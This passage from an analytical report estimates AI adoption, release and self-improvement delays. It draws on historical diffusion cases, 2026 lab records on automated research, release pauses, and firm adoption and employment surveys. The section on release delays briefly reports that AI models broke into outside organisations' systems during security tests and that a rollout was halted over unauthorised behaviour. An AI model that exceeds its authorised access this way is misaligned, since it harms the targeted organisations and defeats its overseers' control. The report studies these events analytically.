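Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding type of seed, is a closer comparison for the adoption delay. As Fink and colleagues recount, he fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn land that farmers had planted with it, and the curves differed greatly between states. Iowa's farmers switched within a few years, while farmers in much of the South started later and switched more slowly.

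Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference. Farmers switched faster where hybrid seed added more value per acre. Seed companies also had to breed varieties for each region's climate, and began where they expected the most sales. The South therefore started late partly because suitable seed arrived late, and its farmers then switched more slowly because each gained less.

AI vendors could likewise adapt a highly capable system to banking before insurance, and large insurers may buy it before small ones because they recover the installation cost sooner. If so, a single adoption curve for all firms would mix industries that start at different times and adopt at different speeds.

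Corn was also easier to adopt than factory electricity because a farmer could test the new seed on one field for one season without rebuilding the farm. An insurer can test AI on a few bug fixes just as easily, but giving it a senior engineer's role is more like rebuilding a factory to use electricity.

### Which delay each case measures

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Closest term in the calculation |
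|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in US factories (Devine) | First sales of power | Half of capacity for driving machinery; productivity surge | About 37 years | Some capability delay, then adoption and reorganisation |
| Electricity in North Carolina cotton mills (Damron) | First all-electric mill | Half of mills | About 25 years | Adoption delay |
| Personal computers (Lichtenberg) | Launch, or an industry's investment | Significant productivity gain; peak effect | 8 years; 12 years | Adoption and proficiency delays together |
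| 15 technologies (Comin and Hobijn) | Invention | Arrival in a country | 45 years on average | Release delay and the first adopters |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa (Griliches) | Start of local use | Use on most corn land | A few years | Adoption delay |

Adding the 45-year average to the cotton mills' adoption delay would count some of the wait twice. The computer figures already include the time firms spent learning to use the machines, so adding a separate proficiency delay would count that time twice as well.

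### How far the comparison with AI holds

Two of the obstacles that Damron identifies are smaller for AI. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that firms can use AI on computers and networks they already have. An insurer can also pay for AI as it uses it, so it needs less capital at the start than a mill owner did, although the AI laboratory still has to build data centres.

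Old investments remain an obstacle. An insurer's ageing claims system can hold up a new way of working, just as the shafts did in a mill, although replacing software usually takes less time than replacing a factory. Mills at first replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts, and an insurer could make a similar partial change by giving its engineers an AI assistant but keeping the same tickets, approvals and release dates.

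Unlike the dynamo, AI could also help firms adopt it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might take over from skilled workers the job of working out how to use a new technology. This is the best reason to expect a shorter delay than in any of the historical cases.

In the case of computers, firms increased their spending on reorganisation in the mid-1990s and the productivity boom followed within a few years, so much of the lag seems to have come before most firms seriously began to reorganise. AI could shorten that wait by showing managers what to change, and it could also speed up the reorganisation itself. But cheaper equipment and the growth of the internet also contributed to the boom, so the national figures cannot show how long reorganisation took by itself.

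Other parts of the delay depend less on technical work. David (2000) says that the changes a major technology requires include new skills, forms of organisation, legal rules and habits of mind, and that these typically take decades. A mill owner could see at once whether a motor turned a loom, but an insurer may have to wait a year for claims to show whether AI priced its policies well. The insurer also has to settle who pays for errors.

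The same bottleneck seems to be returning. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms may need costly investments in data and organisation before AI has the context for complex work. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's finding that spending on AI hardware is rising faster than computer spending did at the same stage, while spending on reorganisation is rising more slowly. Official statistics may miss some of the spending on reorganisation, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

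### Using historical lags in the calculation

These cases support a wide range for the adoption delay. The Iowa corn case shows that most users can switch within a few years if a product is profitable and fits into existing work. But it can take 25 years for half of an industry to adopt something that works, as it did with the cotton mills. The illustrative three-year delay for insurers is near the fast end of this range, which is reasonable for software, but the estimate should have a long tail toward longer delays.

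With a median of 3 years and a sigma of 0.8, the chance of an adoption delay longer than 25 years is only about 0.4%. That is too low given so few precedents. Raising the chance to 5% without changing the median requires a sigma of about 1.3, which increases the mean adoption delay from 4.1 to 6.9 years.

Even a wider range leaves out technologies that never spread. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so the lags they measured cannot be used to estimate how often adoption fails. Estimating the chance that insurers never hand over a senior role requires other evidence.

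The computer results provide a rough check on the adoption and proficiency delays combined. These delays total 5 years in the worked example of the insurer, whereas gains from computers took 8 years to become significant. The difference doesn't show that 5 years is too short, because the 8 years run until an industry has a measurable gain, while the 5 years run until AI does one role at senior level in half of all firms.

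History is much less useful for estimating the other delays. Electric motors did not design better motors, so electrification provides no estimate of the capability delay. The Edison company encouraged factories to buy motors because motors used power during the day, when there was little demand for lighting. A laboratory that holds back a dangerous system has the opposite incentive, so its release delay needs separate evidence. History is only slightly more useful for the proficiency delay, because none of these technologies had to learn a senior employee's judgement.

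## Laboratory records of automated research, release dates and deliberate waits

Both the start of recursive self-improvement and the time a laboratory holds back a finished system depend on what happens inside a few AI companies. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their records, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data.

### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026, Anthropic could trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production codebase. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that no person wrote by hand either. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But an engineer who specifies a feature, corrects Claude twice and reviews the result has still done much of the work, even if Claude wrote every line.

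Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and showed Claude only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, won 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time.

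In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL), which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, a task involves no AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction, and at AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no person takes part. In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

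The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic built the index in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. The index would therefore be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution.

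The index also doesn't convert directly into speed. Suppose its percentages were shares of researchers' time. If the 26% of work at AL4 took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% at AL3 also took half as long, research would be about 2.4 times as fast, but most of the speed-up would then come from work that people still direct closely.

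In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. More than half of even the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

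OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that by October agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so about two-thirds still failed or needed a person. Agents succeeded alone 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

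That last figure matters to an insurer because it concerns ordinary software engineering inside an AI company. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix, and that more research activity does not by itself show that science is moving faster.

### Whether progress has become faster

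In spring 2026, Anthropic doubted that AI had doubled the pace of its progress. Its research staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview, but the company said the productivity uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it observed to double overall progress, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

The Redwood post disputes both parts of this claim. It questions whether staff were four times as productive, and its guess is that if researchers did work five times as fast, that would already be enough to double overall progress. In May, METR (2026) was also sceptical of staff surveys, and criticised the one behind Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, the framing of its questions and how little detail they asked for.

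From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

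The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, this would mean that without AI's help it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

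Lorica also reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories' models. This may be because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make its later acceleration look larger. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high, along with causes other than AI and the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

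Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Those evaluators are outside reviewers to whom Anthropic had promised access similar to an employee's.

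The dispute between METR and Anthropic about the size of the acceleration had narrowed by then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from the documents Anthropic publishes with its models. METR still thought the company's public risk report of August understated what was happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

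Almost all of these figures come from the companies or their staff, as the table shows.

| Measure | Latest value | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
| Four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents finish alone | 35% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
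| Staff's own productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | About 12 times (autumn 2026) | Anthropic employees, in informal polls and interviews that METR reported |
| Pace of capability progress at Anthropic | About 2 times (October 2026) | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The fourth row comes from *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Together, the fourth and fifth rows suggest that a large gain in people's perceived output comes with a much smaller gain in overall progress.

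Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun at Anthropic by the loose threshold of AI writing most of a laboratory's code. If RSI instead begins when AI doubles the pace of progress, October 2026 is a reasonable but uncertain start date. Full RSI had not begun. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

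### The laboratory as the first adopter

The share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes is also a record of adoption. It was a low single-digit percentage in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview, and more than 80% fifteen months later. A logistic curve from 3% to 80% over that time has a growth rate (k) of about 3.9 a year and goes from 10% to 90% in about 13 months. That is roughly twice as fast as in Chen's model and five times as fast as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

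Few other companies could match this. Anthropic's engineers could ask the people who built the tool for help and use new models before customers did. The company didn't have to negotiate a contract with an outside supplier or send its code to one. It also had a strong commercial reason to make the tool work. For an insurer making the same change with the same models, 15 months would be close to the shortest plausible adoption delay for programming.

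A later adopter might still be faster, because Anthropic spent part of the 15 months waiting for better models. Code per engineer began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. An insurer that buys a highly capable system will not have to wait for those improvements, and a new company with no old software might reach 80% within weeks.

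Fifteen months is also a poor guide to senior-level performance, because it measures how quickly Claude took over writing code while Anthropic's engineers still chose the goals and reviewed the work. Even Anthropic, the fastest adopter, had not reached the end of the proficiency delay, although its systems were weaker than the one in the calculation.

The timing may be very different in other roles, especially where mistakes take months to show. At OpenAI, use of coding agents grew faster among researchers than among other teams, according to the company's own figures. Neither company has published a comparable record for its lawyers, accountants or sales staff, so the 15 months should not be used as the lower limit for those jobs.

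### From a finished model to a release

The release delay starts when a system first exists inside the laboratory, but companies rarely announce that date. The closest substitute is either the date training ended or the date of the first known use by staff, depending on the model.

| Model | Inside the laboratory | Outside the laboratory | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | Public release in March 2023 | About 7 months |
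| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff used it by March 2026 | Found security flaws in outside software by mid-2026 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training ended in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | More than 3 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | Training ended in August or September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | More than 1 month |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Training ended in September or October 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | At least several days |
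| GPT-6.1 Astra | Existed by September 2026 | OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September | Open-ended |

The Indian Express lists the three numbered models by their codenames in METR's report. A forecaster who left them out because they have no release date would bias the estimated delay downward, since only models that came out quickly would remain. The forecaster should instead count Model 2 as a delay of at least three months.

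The insurer's illustrative release delay of six months and the 80% range of 0.25 to 6 months that Lifland and Jurkovic used in 2025 are both consistent with these cases. But the upper end of their range now looks too low for a system far more capable than GPT-4. They set it before the laboratories had the incidents of 2026.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations during security tests. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Such behaviour matters more in a capable agent than in a chatbot, so the next systems may need longer testing even if their developers get better at testing.

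Anthropic also became more cautious on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Pausing releases lengthens the release delay, and postponing training may lengthen the capability delay.

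Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is little evidence of how long a company can hold back a product while its rivals sell theirs.

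A long release delay can also hide the acceleration from customers. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The faster pace appears once the data include the internal models. An insurer that dates RSI from the products it can buy will date it too late, and should not add a full release delay to that date.

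### What a wait between generations adds

Amodei has proposed a speed limit on a laboratory's use of its own models for research. The laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's 14-day version is a voluntary trial.

The earlier estimate that eight 14-day waits add 3.7 months assumed that research stops during each wait. In practice, the laboratory continues its research with the previous model.

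Suppose each new model makes research g times as fast as the one before. In a wait of W days, the laboratory does as much with the old model as the new one would have done in W/g days. The time it loses in each generation is therefore

W × (1 − 1/g)

as long as each wait ends before the next model is ready. With g = 1.2, a 14-day wait costs only 2.3 days. The table applies the formula to ten generations of three months each, which take 2.5 years without any waits, and uses 75 days as the middle of the proposed legal range.

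| Wait per generation | Research stops during the wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.6 months | 0.8 months | 1.5 months |
| 75 days | 25 months | 4.1 months | 8.2 months |

A deliberate wait matters more when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when a laboratory has the most to gain from evading it.

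More detailed modelling gives similar results. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With 14-day waits throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

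The effect of the longer wait on the capability delay depends on which milestone counts as RSI onset. If onset means full automation, the wait delays onset by about two months and adds roughly 1.5 to 3 months to the capability delay. If onset was in October 2026, the wait adds the full 3.5 to 5 months to the capability delay. Adding that total to an onset date that already includes the two months would count them twice.

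Lifland assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement, and calls this assumption generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid the wait under such a rule by deploying many small improvements one after another, unless the rule compared each model with the last one to complete a full wait.

Postponing a training run delays progress by less than the length of the postponement. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays progress by only two to three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms during the wait, so the eventual run uses better training methods. Adding the full six weeks to the capability delay would be right only if all other research stopped too.

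Nolan reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 others. The transfers could also slow capability research, depending on how much of the staff's former work AI can take over.

### Whether the waits will last

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. By Lifland's estimate, the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would add less than six months. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely.

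Lifland supports much longer waits. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models when they cross a capability threshold. If governments adopted his plan, the capability delay would depend far more on negotiations than on the strength of the research loop.

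Mowshowitz doubts that the measures can be enforced. He writes that laboratories already test their models, and that a legal duty to do so changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. He also thinks the embedded evaluators have received less access than the companies promised. A waiting period would also be hard to enforce if only the laboratory knew when a model had started to help with research.

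Others oppose any slowdown. The Indian Express names Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump among those who disagreed with Amodei's call. Anthropic itself has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up.

Competition also limits how much delay one company's caution can add, because the insurer can buy from whichever laboratory first offers a highly capable system. If the leader would offer one in 12 months and its closest rival in 14, a three-month delay at the leader postpones the earliest possible purchase by only two months. If both laboratories delay by three months, the earliest possible purchase is three months later.

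A legal wait is uncertain, so the calculation should include it in only some simulation runs. An analyst who thinks a 60-to-90-day rule has a one-in-three chance of becoming law before the end of 2027 could add up to five months to a third of the runs and nothing to the rest. The average effect would be under two months, which is small compared with the insurer's adoption delay.

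## Company records of adoption, output and employment by seniority

Most surveys count an insurer as an AI user whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or the company has rebuilt its claims software around AI agents. Published estimates of the share of American firms using AI in 2026 therefore range from about a quarter to 86%. The adoption delay ends when a firm uses AI in production, so estimating it requires a stricter measure than most of these surveys use.

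### From any use to a redesigned process

The US Census Bureau uses one of the loosest measures of adoption. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses, from a pool of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Until November 2025 the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has covered AI used in any business function. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% with the new wording. Treating the two series as one would therefore overstate the growth in adoption.

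Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then had to change the wording again because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% at the same time, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27% to 28%.

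The measured rate of AI adoption is much higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. Willison's averages for autumn 2026 are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five.

Executives report much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. An October revision, which covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, raised the share of firms to 78%, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026).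 Some of the increase may come from the new sample.

Fewer firms have redesigned their work around AI than use it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had completed its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), also in The Tribune, adds that 18% of the AI users had agents and 73% spent less than $100 a month or nothing. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so the gap between use and full integration is more informative than either figure alone.

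McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

| What counts as adoption | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any use in the past two weeks | US employers, in Census data from Kent Applied | 25% |
| Active use by the firm | Executives in four countries, surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | 69% |
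| Any use by a small business | Goldman Sachs programme alumni, reported by The Tribune | 86% |
| Scaling agents | Companies with revenue above $1 billion, surveyed by McKinsey | 40% |
| Full integration into core operations | The same Goldman Sachs alumni | 15% |

Usage records are less vague than surveys. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations. The researchers work at OpenAI, except for two outside academics whom it paid as contractors. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025, so these firms accounted for about half of the increase.

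Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. A change that reached all customers at once, such as a better model, fits this more closely than firms slowly learning to use the product. If learning had been the cause, firms that started at different times should have accelerated at different times.

The researchers also examined who used ChatGPT six months after a firm bought it, in a sample of 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. At the average firm, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff 11%. In a smaller sample with classified messages, more than half of active users wrote documentation with it in a given week. This use is broad, but it does not mean that AI has taken over any role. The data do not include the total number of employees in each role, so they cannot show what proportion of a firm's engineers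 use the product.

Chat records also omit the AI that firms build into their own software. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that 77% of business use through Claude's programming interface was automation, compared with about half of use in the chat product. An insurer could run much of its claims processing through such an interface while its staff rarely opened a chatbot.

### What spending adds

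Revenue measures how much firms spend on AI, which a yes-or-no survey cannot. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Amodei's figures for the same years were more than twice as high, probably because he gave annualised revenue at the end of each year. By either measure, revenue grew roughly tenfold a year.

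Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, to $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that annualised revenue was $81 billion by the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. At that monthly rate, revenue would also grow nearly fivefold in a year.

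Much of this growth comes from firms that were already customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over twelve months had grown about thirteenfold. If the two figures cover the same revenue, existing customers account for about two-thirds of the increase.

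*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. At the $150 an hour used earlier for a senior engineer, $100,000 pays for about four months of one person's work. A company with tens of thousands of employees could spend that much on a trial. About 1,900 customers brought in more than $1 million and about 250 more than $10 million, and these are more likely to be using AI in production.

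Some of Anthropic's revenue is hard to assign to any one firm's adoption. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If either customer sells Claude inside its own product, its bill covers use by many other companies. Use also grew faster than spending, because price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the growth in third-quarter revenue, according to Nolan.

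MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of the revenue comes from charges for the text that models process, and less from subscriptions. Revenue therefore tracks agents' work better than subscriber counts would, although companies also pay for agents' failed attempts. Revenue of $81 billion a year is about 0.16% of the $50 trillion that Patel gave for the world's wages. This suggests that most firms have given AI little of the work they pay people to do, although AI work may be far cheaper than the human work it replaces.

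### More code than finished software

Programming is the best field for comparing activity with results, because software companies record both. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article on their work. Downloads did not rise in proportion.

By the largest figure, developers did 2.8 times as much coding and released 1.3 times as much software, which is about 2.2 times as much coding per release. Some of the extra code may have made releases bigger or better. Some may have been discarded experiments, which take little effort when AI writes them, and the rest may have been waiting for someone to check it.

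When review time is limited, a large increase in the number of changes written can lead to little or no increase in the number released. Suppose the insurer's developers write 40 changes a week and its senior engineers have time to review 50. If AI raises the number written by 150%, to 100, the senior engineers can still review only 50. The number released then rises by 25%, and the queue grows by 50 changes every week. If AI-written changes also take 25% longer to check, the senior engineers can review only 40 a week, and the insurer releases as many as it did before.

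The insurer could let AI approve routine changes. If 60 of the 100 need no human review, the senior engineers can check the other 40, and all 100 can be released. But deciding which changes are safe to release is part of a senior engineer's job, so AI can remove this bottleneck only by taking over some senior-level work. The time before the insurer allows that is part of the proficiency delay.

More of the gain can be lost after release because customers have limited time to try new software. A 30% increase in releases may therefore attract few extra downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure for an insurer, whose programmers mostly write software for its own staff. A better measure is whether the insurer settles claims faster or at lower cost, which depends on claims handlers changing how they work.

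Activity can also rise because managers demand it. He et al. (2026) tracked 802 developers who worked under a mandate to double output. Developers can partly meet such a target by splitting one code change into two, so counts of changes become less reliable just when a company is trying hardest to adopt AI. A company that wants to know whether its tools work should set targets for results its customers would notice.

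The loss between activity and results also appears across whole companies. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment over three years, although they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Small-business owners who used AI were more positive in the Goldman Sachs survey, where 93% reported a positive effect and 74% named efficiency and time savings, but 84% had not changed their workforce. Owners may spend the time they save on work that doesn't show up in the accounts.

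### Junior hiring and senior work

If AI were replacing staff, this might show up in employment records before productivity statistics. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for many American employers. They group workers by age and by how much of their occupation's work AI could do, then compare the groups within each firm.

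In the first version, from August 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Although its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the August 2026 update puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023, while senior employment did not. The fall came mostly from slower hiring, and adopters did not dismiss more juniors.

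This definition of adoption is far stricter than the Census Bureau's, since few firms that use AI advertise such a post. But the firms that advertise one may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. For example, a company reorganising its technology might want experienced staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

Interest rates, which rose sharply from 2022, offer another explanation. Comparing workers within one firm removes the effect of a firm cutting all its hiring, but higher rates could also make juniors in particular less attractive, because their benefit to the firm comes later. Suppose a new graduate costs the insurer $30,000 more than they produce in the first year and brings in an extra $36,000 two years later. If the insurer's cost of capital is 5% a year, that later gain is worth about $32,700 today, so hiring the graduate is profitable. At 10%, the gain is worth about $29,800,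 so the insurer loses money by hiring.

Remote work may also have hurt juniors, who learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs that can be done from home, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that occupations suited to remote work did not by themselves drive their result. This makes remote work a weaker explanation, but it may still account for a smaller part of the effect.

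Tabarrok notes that in the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not affected their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. About 18% of firms used AI at the time, so if all the reported cuts came from those firms, about one in nine of them had reduced its workforce. Because these answers cover only total employment, they could miss a shift toward senior staff, such as an insurer hiring two experienced engineers instead of a planned graduate intake.

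The fall in junior employment would not show that AI can do senior work, even if AI caused all of it. An insurer might have ten junior engineers who write routine code and five senior engineers who specify and check it. If AI writes most of the routine code, the insurer needs fewer juniors but still needs all five seniors, and perhaps a sixth to handle the longer review queue. Junior employment would then fall while senior employment held steady, a pattern that suggests employers still need experienced people to take responsibility for the work.

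Employers may also cut junior hiring before AI can do junior work. A manager who expects much better AI in two years has little reason to spend three years training a graduate. In that case the employment figures would reflect employers' expectations, and they could fall further even if the systems firms use did not improve.

Usage data fit the idea that AI mostly helps with junior tasks, but they also fit other explanations. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. Young staff may have more work that suits a chatbot, or they may be more willing to use one. One message from a senior engineer about the design of a claims system could also matter more than a week of requests from a junior employee.

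Only evidence about senior work could show that the proficiency delay had ended. Firms would need fewer experienced engineers to produce the same amount of working software, or would let AI release important changes without their approval, and the number of serious failures would stay the same. Cuts in graduate hiring could make this harder to observe, because after several years fewer people would have enough experience to be promoted. Senior employment could then fall even if AI had not improved.

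### What the records imply for the adoption delay

A logistic curve through the Census readings of November 2025 and October 2026 has a speed, k, of 0.50 a year. Averaging the first six and the last six surveys in that period gives 0.48, so the result does not depend on two noisy readings. The old question also gives about 0.5 for the two years after September 2023. At this speed, half of American firms would use AI in some part of their business by about the end of 2028, six years after ChatGPT appeared. Firms that employ half of all workers would be using it by around mid-2027.

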